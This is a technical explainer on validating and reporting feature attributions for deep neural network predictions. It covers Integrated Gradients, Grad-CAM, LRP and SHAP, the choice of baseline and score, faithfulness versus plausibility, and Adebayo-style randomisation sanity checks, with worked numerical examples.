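# Reporting and validating explanations of deep neural network predictions

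## What an attribution is and what there is to validate

Feature attribution techniques explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to one output of the model. The features of a loan application might be income, existing debts and years in the current job. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and the numbers are usually shown as colours over the picture, forming a heatmap (many papers write "saliency map"). Engineers use attributions to debug deep neural networks, auditors use them to check whether a model relies on evidence it should not use, and some systems show them to the doctor or loan officer who must act on a prediction.

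An attribution can look sensible and still misdescribe the network it came from. Nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare it with, and in *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) name this lack of a ground truth as the reason attribution methods are so hard to assess. Validation therefore has to rely on indirect tests, and what those tests can establish depends on what the attribution scores are supposed to mean.

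### From an input to a score

A deep neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe such an output as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

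$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

An attribution explains a single number, the score, and whoever computes the attribution has to choose either the logit or the probability as that score. A class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because it depends on the logits of all classes. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1. The probability of "cat" is then 73%. If the logit for "dog" drops to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 88%, although the evidence for a cat hasn't changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason.

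In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a reference input. The reference input, usually called a baseline, represents the absence of evidence; for images it is often plain black. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they do this.

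### The main methods

The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but it gives zero wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the method gives the feature no credit for the output.

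Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG). It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$, then multiplies by how far each feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\Delta = x - x'$ is the move from the reference to the input, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score $F$ with respect to feature $i$. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, so a value of 2 means two points of score.

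Two more methods use the network's layers. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional networks, whose inner layers hold grids of numbers marking where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method weights each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part. The heatmap therefore shows only evidence for the class, and it is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the standard image network VGG. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it and keeping the total constant. Bach and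 colleagues define the method by a set of constraints, which several rules satisfy, and these rules produce different heatmaps.

The remaining methods only need to run the network on altered inputs. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and recorded the output at each position. The fall in the score is the attribution of the covered region. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian with a ball, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), switches off random sets of words or image patches and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Shapley-value methods, including SHAP from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting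 Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017), average the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so in practice software approximates the average.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Consider a model with three features whose score for class A is

$$3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

The input is (1,1,1) and the reference input is (0,0,0), so the score is 5 at the input and 0 at the reference. $x_1$ adds 3 points regardless of the other features' values. $x_2$ and $x_3$ together add 2 points, but either alone adds nothing.

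All three features equal $\alpha$ along the line that IG follows from the reference to the input. The gradient for $x_1$ is 3 everywhere. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2x_3 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1 as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $x_3$ is the same by symmetry. IG is therefore (3,1,1), which sums to the score of 5.

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to 0 and measures how much the score falls. The score falls from 5 to 2 without $x_1$, and from 5 to 3 without $x_2$ or without $x_3$. The attributions are therefore (3,2,2), which sum to 7, though the score is only 5.

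Both attributions are arithmetically correct. The 2 points from the product disappear when either $x_2$ or $x_3$ is removed, so occlusion counts them twice, whereas IG splits them between the two. The occlusion figure for $x_2$ gives the correct score without $x_2$, which is 3, while subtracting IG's 1 would give 4. Dividing the 5 points into shares requires IG, because the occlusion figures add up to 2 points more than the score.

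| Question | Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the score change with each feature, at the input? | Gradient | 3 | 2 | 2 | no meaning |
| How much score goes when this feature alone is 0? | Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| How do the 5 points divide along the straight line from the reference? | IG | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| How much does this feature add on average, over all orders of switching features on? | Shapley value | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

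LIME can give the values in either pair of rows, depending on how it weights the feature combinations. A linear fit that gives equal weight to all eight on/off combinations of the features has coefficients (3,1,1). If nearly all the weight goes to the input and to the variants with one feature missing, the coefficients approach (3,2,2).

IG and the Shapley value agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1,3) with a reference of zero, where IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two features. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

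Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. They are right, but an attribution can still be wrong. With the reference at zero, $x_1$ is worth 3 under every row of the table, so an attribution of (0,1,1) would be wrong under all of them. A reviewer can validate only a claim, meaning the numbers together with the question they are supposed to answer. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating attributions as causal effects, which would require assumptions about how the data arose that studies rarely state.

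### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Real networks do not come with a formula that anyone can check by hand, so people may judge an attribution by whether it makes sense, but this tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

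An attribution can be faithful without being plausible. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same approach as several recent studies to train networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from figures in scientific publications and various websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Heatmaps for these networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, other annotations and laterality markers, the small letters that tell left from right, which no radiologist would accept as a sign of disease.

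The heatmaps were still accurate. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker more typical of positive cases and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The style of the markers differed between the two sources, and the networks had learned to use the difference. They lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. A reviewer who rejected the heatmap because it looked implausible would have missed the best available warning about the network.

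Shortcuts like this can greatly improve a network's score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of the messages containing it were in the atheism class.

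An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is worse, because nothing prompts anyone to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation that does not describe the model. The judge believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds, and this mistake has legal consequences. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

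### Why a convincing picture is no evidence

A picture that highlights the bird in a photograph can be produced without any contribution from the network, yet viewers find such a heatmap persuasive because they already know where the bird is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from common methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces contours and involves no trained model. The edge detector's pictures were strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods, and its edges often fell on the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the class. One of the most similar methods was Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

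A heatmap may highlight the object because the network relies on it or because the method outlines objects regardless, and it may highlight the background because the network relies on that or because the method is faulty. Inspecting the heatmap does not distinguish these cases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and so would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they object to scoring explanations against human labels of where the evidence should be, since this measures agreement with people, and a network can be right for reasons people would not think of.

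Plausibility becomes useful once other tests have shown that a method reflects what the network computes, because an implausible heatmap is then a good reason to investigate the network.

### What to test, and in what order

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The properties to test are as follows.

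- Dependence on the model: the explanation should change when the network's learned weights do.
- Class sensitivity: the explanation should change as it should when a different class is explained for the same input. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical.
- Faithfulness: the numbers should match how the score actually behaves, for example when parts of the input are missing.
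- Stability: the explanation should change little under changes that should not matter, such as faint noise that leaves the prediction alone. Nielsen and colleagues add that it should change markedly when a tiny malicious alteration flips the prediction.
- Usefulness: people should do some stated task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, even though the highlights would contain no information about which words the model had used.

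It makes sense to test the first two properties first because the tests are easy to run and a clear failure is enough to reject a method. They only require running the attribution method a few more times, on a copy of the network with scrambled weights or for another class, and need no labels or volunteers. If the explanation stays the same after the weights are scrambled, it cannot be describing what the network learned, and further tests are unnecessary. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using their randomisation checks this way before anyone deploys a method. Passing is much weaker evidence, since the plain gradient passes their checks but gave no credit to the only feature of the one-feature network above.

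Tests that remove parts of the input take many more runs of the network and are harder to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. The network may behave arbitrarily on such out-of-distribution inputs. Studies with people cost the most, and the punctuation example shows how such a study could succeed with an explanation that would have failed a check that takes a few minutes of computing.

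Every method is likely to fail somewhere. An explanation simplifies the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and anyone who looks hard enough can always find one. They would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and then decided whether that is enough for the intended use.

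## Stating what is explained and how it is computed

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, treat an attribution method as a function of an image, a model and a set of settings. The settings determine what the attribution values measure, so two analysts can get different but correct explanations of the same prediction by the same network. It's best to write the settings down before computing anything, because an analyst who sees the heatmaps first can pick whichever settings produce the most sensible one. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist covers most of these settings.

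### The score

The score can be a logit, a probability or a loss (the quantity that training minimises). *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows how much explanations of logits and probabilities can differ. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that a network has two classes, "cat" and "dog", and that brightening a pixel by one unit raises both logits by 2. The gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to that pixel is then 2, but the gradient of the "cat" probability is 0. Two networks can therefore have identical probabilities around an input but very different logit heatmaps.

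Probabilities have a different problem, which is that their gradients nearly vanish when the prediction is confident. In a two-class network, the gradient of a probability $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. Lerma and Lucas therefore lean towards logits for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only at the input, and towards probabilities for IG, which also uses gradients along the path from the reference to the input. They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. For the true class, this is the usual training loss with the sign reversed. If the prediction is wrong, an attribution of the loss explains the score of the true class, which the network did not choose.

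The choice between logit and probability also affects what a heatmap shows when a picture contains two objects. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), Grad-CAM on the logit for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the same photograph. Using the probability amounts to subtracting the other classes' heatmaps, which removes the dog. The logit is therefore suited to showing evidence for a cat, and the probability to showing what favours a cat over the alternatives. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods gave significantly different results for the logit and the probability, and that work on attribution often doesn't distinguish them clearly.

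A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own logit and probability. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability of each output token separately in a translation system and found, for example, that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains the logit of the next token at each step and combines the results across steps. An analyst could also explain the probability of the whole answer. If an analyst highlights a word in the prompt without naming the score, readers can't tell whether the word affected the model's verdict or just the phrasing of one later sentence. The analyst should also record the exact output, since the same prompt can produce different text on another run.

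### The unit

Attributions can refer to pixels, image regions, tokens, words or table columns, and a reader can't compare them without knowing how the analyst combined smaller units into larger ones. Suppose a model splits a word into three tokens with attributions of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. Averaging them gives the word an attribution of 0.1, taking the largest gives 0.5, and adding them, the only one of the three methods that preserves the total, gives 0.3.

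XRAI groups pixels into regions and ranks the regions by total attribution divided by area. A region of 100 pixels with a total of 2 therefore ranks above a region of 1,000 pixels with a total of 10.

When features are grouped before Shapley values are computed, the group's value can differ from the sum of its features' separate values. If the score is $x_1x_2x_3$, the input is (1,1,1) and the reference is zero, each feature receives 1/3, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ together receive 2/3. If the software treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one unit, that unit and $x_3$ share the score equally, and the pair receives 1/2.

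### The reference input

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the reference, so a feature equal to its reference value always receives zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, note that with a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale receive no attribution. They also imagine a medical model with a reference of zero for every measurement, where a blood sugar of zero would receive no attribution even though it would be fatal.

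The reference can also change how an explanation divides credit among features. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), the IG attributions are (3,1,1) with a reference of (0,0,0) and (3,0,2) with a reference of (0,1,0). Both sum to 5, but $x_2$ is already 1 in the second reference, so $x_3$ gets all the credit for the $2x_2x_3$ term.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references for images and did not find a best one. The table includes their main options and two others.

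| Reference | What it compares the input with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image or all zeros | no light, or a zero in every field | zero may have a meaning of its own |
| Most distant image within the valid colour range | the value furthest from each pixel's own | contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred copy | the same image without fine detail | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
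| Random noise | arbitrary pixel values | some pixels match by chance, so it takes several draws |
| Many training examples, averaging the attributions | cases the model has seen | takes more computation to converge |
| Mean of the data | an average case | the average case may never occur |
| Point on the decision boundary | an input the model cannot decide about | someone has to search for it |

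Later measurements suggest that the effect is large. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, a measure that gives a heatmap a higher value if the model's score rises quickly when the top pixels are restored and falls quickly when they are deleted. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero reference, 0.272 with a mean-colour one and 0.304 with a blurred one. Guided IG, a variant that follows a different path, scored 0.254, 0.332 and 0.288. Guided IG therefore scored much higher than IG with the all-zero reference but lower with the blurred one, so a paper that reported only one reference could support either ranking. Some of the differences may come from the test itself, since Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred reference did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels it removed. Papers therefore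 need to state the replacement value used in a removal test separately from the reference used by IG.

The problem also arises outside photography. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review studies in neuroimaging and geoscience where changing the reference changed the attributions. In particle physics, an all-zero input generally doesn't correspond to any physical object, so *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) requires the reference to come from the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that even the mean of the data may be a state that never occurs, but notes that an explicit reference has the advantage of making clear what question is being asked.

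Researchers disagree about what makes a reference neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one whose score is near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole score. Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral reference lies on the decision boundary, where the classes score equally. In a two-class model the probability there is 0.5, so the attributions would only account for the difference from 0.5. Their experiments use synthetic data, so it's unclear how well the idea works for real images. Under either definition, a suitable score isn't enough. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone can alter a picture of a microscope almost invisibly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and that attributions computed against that picture would partly reflect the alteration.

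The most defensible reference is usually the one the reader wants to compare against. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how their application differs from successful ones, which is a reason to use successful applications as references. Text models may have no such natural reference. Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word's numerical representation with zeros. This isn't a valid input, but they report that it works well because training tends to give unimportant words small values.

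### How to fill in absent features

Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when only some features are present. Most models cannot run on part of an input, so the software must fill in the missing values. It can copy them from a single reference input, or it can draw them from the data and average the outputs. The interventional (or marginal) approach draws them without regard to the features that are present, while the conditional approach draws them only from cases that match those features.

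The interventional and conditional approaches can disagree sharply. Take a model $f = x_1$ with a second feature, $x_2$, that is always an exact copy of the first. Both have a mean of 0, and the input is (1,1). The model's average output depends on which features are present:

| Present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
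| both | 1 | 1 |

If only $x_2$ is present, the interventional approach draws $x_1$ from all the data, and the average is 0. The conditional approach draws only cases where $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is also 1 in those cases, so the average is 1. The Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds in each of the two possible orders. Under the interventional approach, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, which gives (1,0). Under the conditional approach, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which gives (0.5,0.5).

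*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses almost the same example to argue for the interventional approach, since the model does not use $x_2$. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages.

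The interventional approach runs the model on combinations such as (1,−1), which can't occur if $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. That's harmless here, but a real network may behave arbitrarily on out-of-distribution inputs. The conditional approach avoids such inputs but needs a second model of how the features are related, and that model can be wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both as serious issues. It also describes a disagreement about whether to give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Some researchers find giving it credit paradoxical, while others want to because the feature may influence the output indirectly, through related features.

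The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should follow from the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses the applicant's age needs interventional values. If the auditor instead wants to know whether age is informative about the model's output, perhaps through its relationship with years in employment, they need conditional values. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on this choice. Under either choice, a zero doesn't prove that the feature never contributed, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Naming the software isn't enough to identify the choice, because TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, offers both an interventional and an approximately conditional option.

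### Path, steps and samples

The plain gradient misses features whose effect on the score has levelled off, a problem known as gradient saturation. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs steeply from 0 and levels off just below 1. At $x = 1$ the gradient is $5e^{-5}$, or about 0.034. IG with a reference of 0 gives

$$\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\, d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$$

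Both numbers are correct. A small change to $x$ barely affects the score when $x = 1$, but changing $x$ from 0 to 1 produces the entire score.

Software usually approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. With $m$ steps, Sundararajan and colleagues use the points $1/m$, $2/m$ and so on up to 1. Because of completeness, anyone can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in score. Here the difference is 0.993, and there is only one attribution to add up:

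| Steps | IG estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.766 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.874 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.969 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.2% |

Sundararajan and colleagues treat a gap of 5% as good enough, which takes 50 steps here. Taking the gradient in the middle of each interval instead of at the end gives 0.983 with only 10 steps, a gap of 1%.

This check can miss errors because it only tests the sum. For example, for the score $e^{-5x_2} - e^{-5x_1} + x_3$ at (1,1,1) with a reference of zero, the correct attributions are (0.993, −0.993, 1). A single step gives (0.034, −0.034, 1), which has the same sum of 1. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that, in general, the gap is only a lower bound on the error. It's therefore worth also doubling the number of steps and checking that the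 individual attributions stay the same.

The number of steps required varies a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough, but needed 100 to 1,000 for translation. Swain and Singhi ran IG on about 40,000 photographs with the image network InceptionV3 and measured gaps of 71% with 16 steps, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports that a method that divides the score among paths through the network had a gap below 1% with only 8 steps on images of the digit 3. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly. A paper should therefore report both the number of steps and the measured gap.

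IG's straight-line path is also a choice. Every path between the same two points gives the same total, but may divide it differently among the features. In $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, a path that raises $x_2$ to 1 before changing $x_3$ attributes both points from the product to $x_3$. Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) introduced to reduce noise, changes the least important features first. In theory its attributions still add up to the score difference, but Swain and Singhi measured a gap of 61% even with 128 steps.

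The analyst has to repeat a sampled Shapley value calculation with different random seeds to estimate its sampling error, and report the seeds, the number of samples and the spread of the results. Comparing sums does not reveal this error. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, forces the attributions to add up to the right total however few samples it uses. If the software samples random orders of the features, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

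### Layer and display

Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer. In VGG, the pooling layer that Lerma and Lucas use has only 7 by 7 cells, a quarter as many as the last convolutional layer, which comes just before it. If a paper doesn't name the layer, a reader can't tell whether a broad patch of colour reflects the network or the size of the cells. Huang and Chan's method combines several layers of a language model, so its users need to list those layers.

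Turning the numbers into colours discards more information. Sturmfels and colleagues add up the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels, take the absolute value, and cap the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate. The order matters because a pixel with +2 for red and −2 for green gets 0 if the analyst adds first and 4 if the analyst takes absolute values first.

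Absolute values also hide the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and their interiors were negative, which suggested that the network focused on the boundary. With absolute values, both would have looked important. For ordinary photographs, they instead multiplied the image's pixels by the attributions, which keeps dark pixels dark however much they contributed.

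Many programs also stretch each heatmap to fill the colour scale, so an image whose largest attribution is 0.01 looks as vivid as one whose largest attribution is 5. A numbered colour bar solves this, provided that heatmaps meant for comparison share the same scale. Smoothing should also be reported, because it can merge separate spots into one region.

### Attributions are not causal claims about the world

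Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a model's inputs and the features of the real object that those inputs describe. Interventional Shapley values summarise how the model's output changes when its inputs are changed. They don't show what would happen if someone changed the real features. DeGrave and colleagues showed that swapping the markers on chest X-rays affected their network's predictions. The markers clearly don't cause COVID-19, but with features such as income or blood pressure, it is easier to mistake an effect on the prediction for an effect on the real outcome.

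Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim, all found in published papers, that attributions alone don't support: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. The second claim can be false even as a description of the model. For example, IG gives $x$ an attribution of 0.993 in $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, but raising $x$ from 1 to 2 adds less than 0.007 to the score.

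*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a variant of Shapley values that accounts for how features affect one another. It requires causal knowledge about the features, and its results are only as reliable as that knowledge. Morasso and colleagues hope that the signs of attributions will help researchers discover new biomarkers. An attribution can suggest a candidate biomarker, but confirming it requires evidence about patients.

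For an imaginary model that predicts loan defaults, the difference in wording might look like this:

| Oversteps | Supported by the calculation |
|---|---|
| "Debt is causing this applicant's risk of default." | "Compared with the average successful applicant, the debt entry adds 0.8 to the model's logit for default, according to IG." |
| "Paying off 1,000 of debt would lower the score by 0.8." | "Lowering the debt entry by 1,000, with all other entries unchanged, lowers the model's logit by 0.3." |
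| "Debt matters more than income for default." | "Over 500 test applications, debt had a larger average absolute attribution than income in this model." |

The figure of 0.3 comes from rerunning the model with the lower debt entry. This is usually easier than computing an attribution, and it answers the applicant's question more directly.

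## Checking that the explanation depends on the trained model

Adebayo and colleagues describe two randomisation checks that remove what a network has learned and test whether its attributions change. One overwrites the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels.

### Overwriting the weights

The weight check has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for one input and one class with the trained network.
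2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one that produces the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the heatmap again for the same input and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, measure again, and continue until no trained weights remain.

A variant randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others alone, to find out which layers the explanation depends on.

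Adebayo and colleagues ran the check on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Their main similarity measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the pixel rankings of two heatmaps. They calculated it for both signed attributions and their absolute values. For the photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

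The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation one to get finer detail. For a separate network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation heatmap looked virtually the same whether the weights were trained or entirely random.

For IG, and for the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the correlation stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation.

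Taking absolute values can make heatmaps from a trained network and a random one correlate strongly even when the signed heatmaps do not. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0,0,1,1), and the gradients for the last two are 0.8 and 0.6 in the trained network but −0.7 and 0.9 in the random one. Multiplying pixels by gradients gives (0,0,0.8,0.6) and (0,0,−0.7,0.9), which have a correlation of −0.11. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 0.93, because both heatmaps are zero wherever the image is zero. The effect is especially strong for MNIST digits because their background pixels are zero.

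The result for Guided Backpropagation needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the method's heatmaps identical when the layers near the input were randomised. Their own version still produced the same heatmap after they randomised the last layer. The method therefore still fails, but it ignores only the later layers, not the whole network. The same bug may have affected the bone-age comparison.

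### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the label check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training examples right. Shuffling removes any connection between pictures and labels, so the network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's heatmaps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

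The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps also changed, but most of the digit still had positive values. Integrated Gradients attributions often changed sign, yet the digit remained so clear that an analyst could have mistaken the heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

This check tests whether an explanation reflects the relationship between inputs and labels. If a model trained on shuffled diagnoses produced the same heatmaps for CT scans as the original model, the heatmaps could not be showing what connects a scan to its diagnosis. The check requires the training data and a full training run, so a reviewer who has only the finished network can run only the weight check.

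### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Guided Backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a different rule for passing relevance back through the network. Sixt and colleagues tested a range of these methods on the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and on a six-layer network. Most of the methods produced explanations that hardly depended on the later layers.

The simplest case is the $\alpha1\beta0$ version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which a neuron's relevance goes only to the neurons that raised its input, in proportion to how much each one raised it. The shares for a layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and passing relevance through several layers means multiplying their matrices.

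Suppose each layer has two neurons and every layer has the same matrix. Two layers then give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3\\0.4 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3\\0.4 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.48 & 0.39\\0.52 & 0.61\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the result of starting with all the relevance on the first neuron, say for "cat", and the second column is the result of starting on the second, for "dog". The columns grow more alike with every layer:

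| Layers | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

After five layers the product is close to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one vector. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector gives a multiple of that same column vector. The layers near the output can then change only the overall scale or sign of the heatmap, and rescaling for display removes the change in scale. The layers near the input still determine the column vector, so randomising them changes the heatmap.

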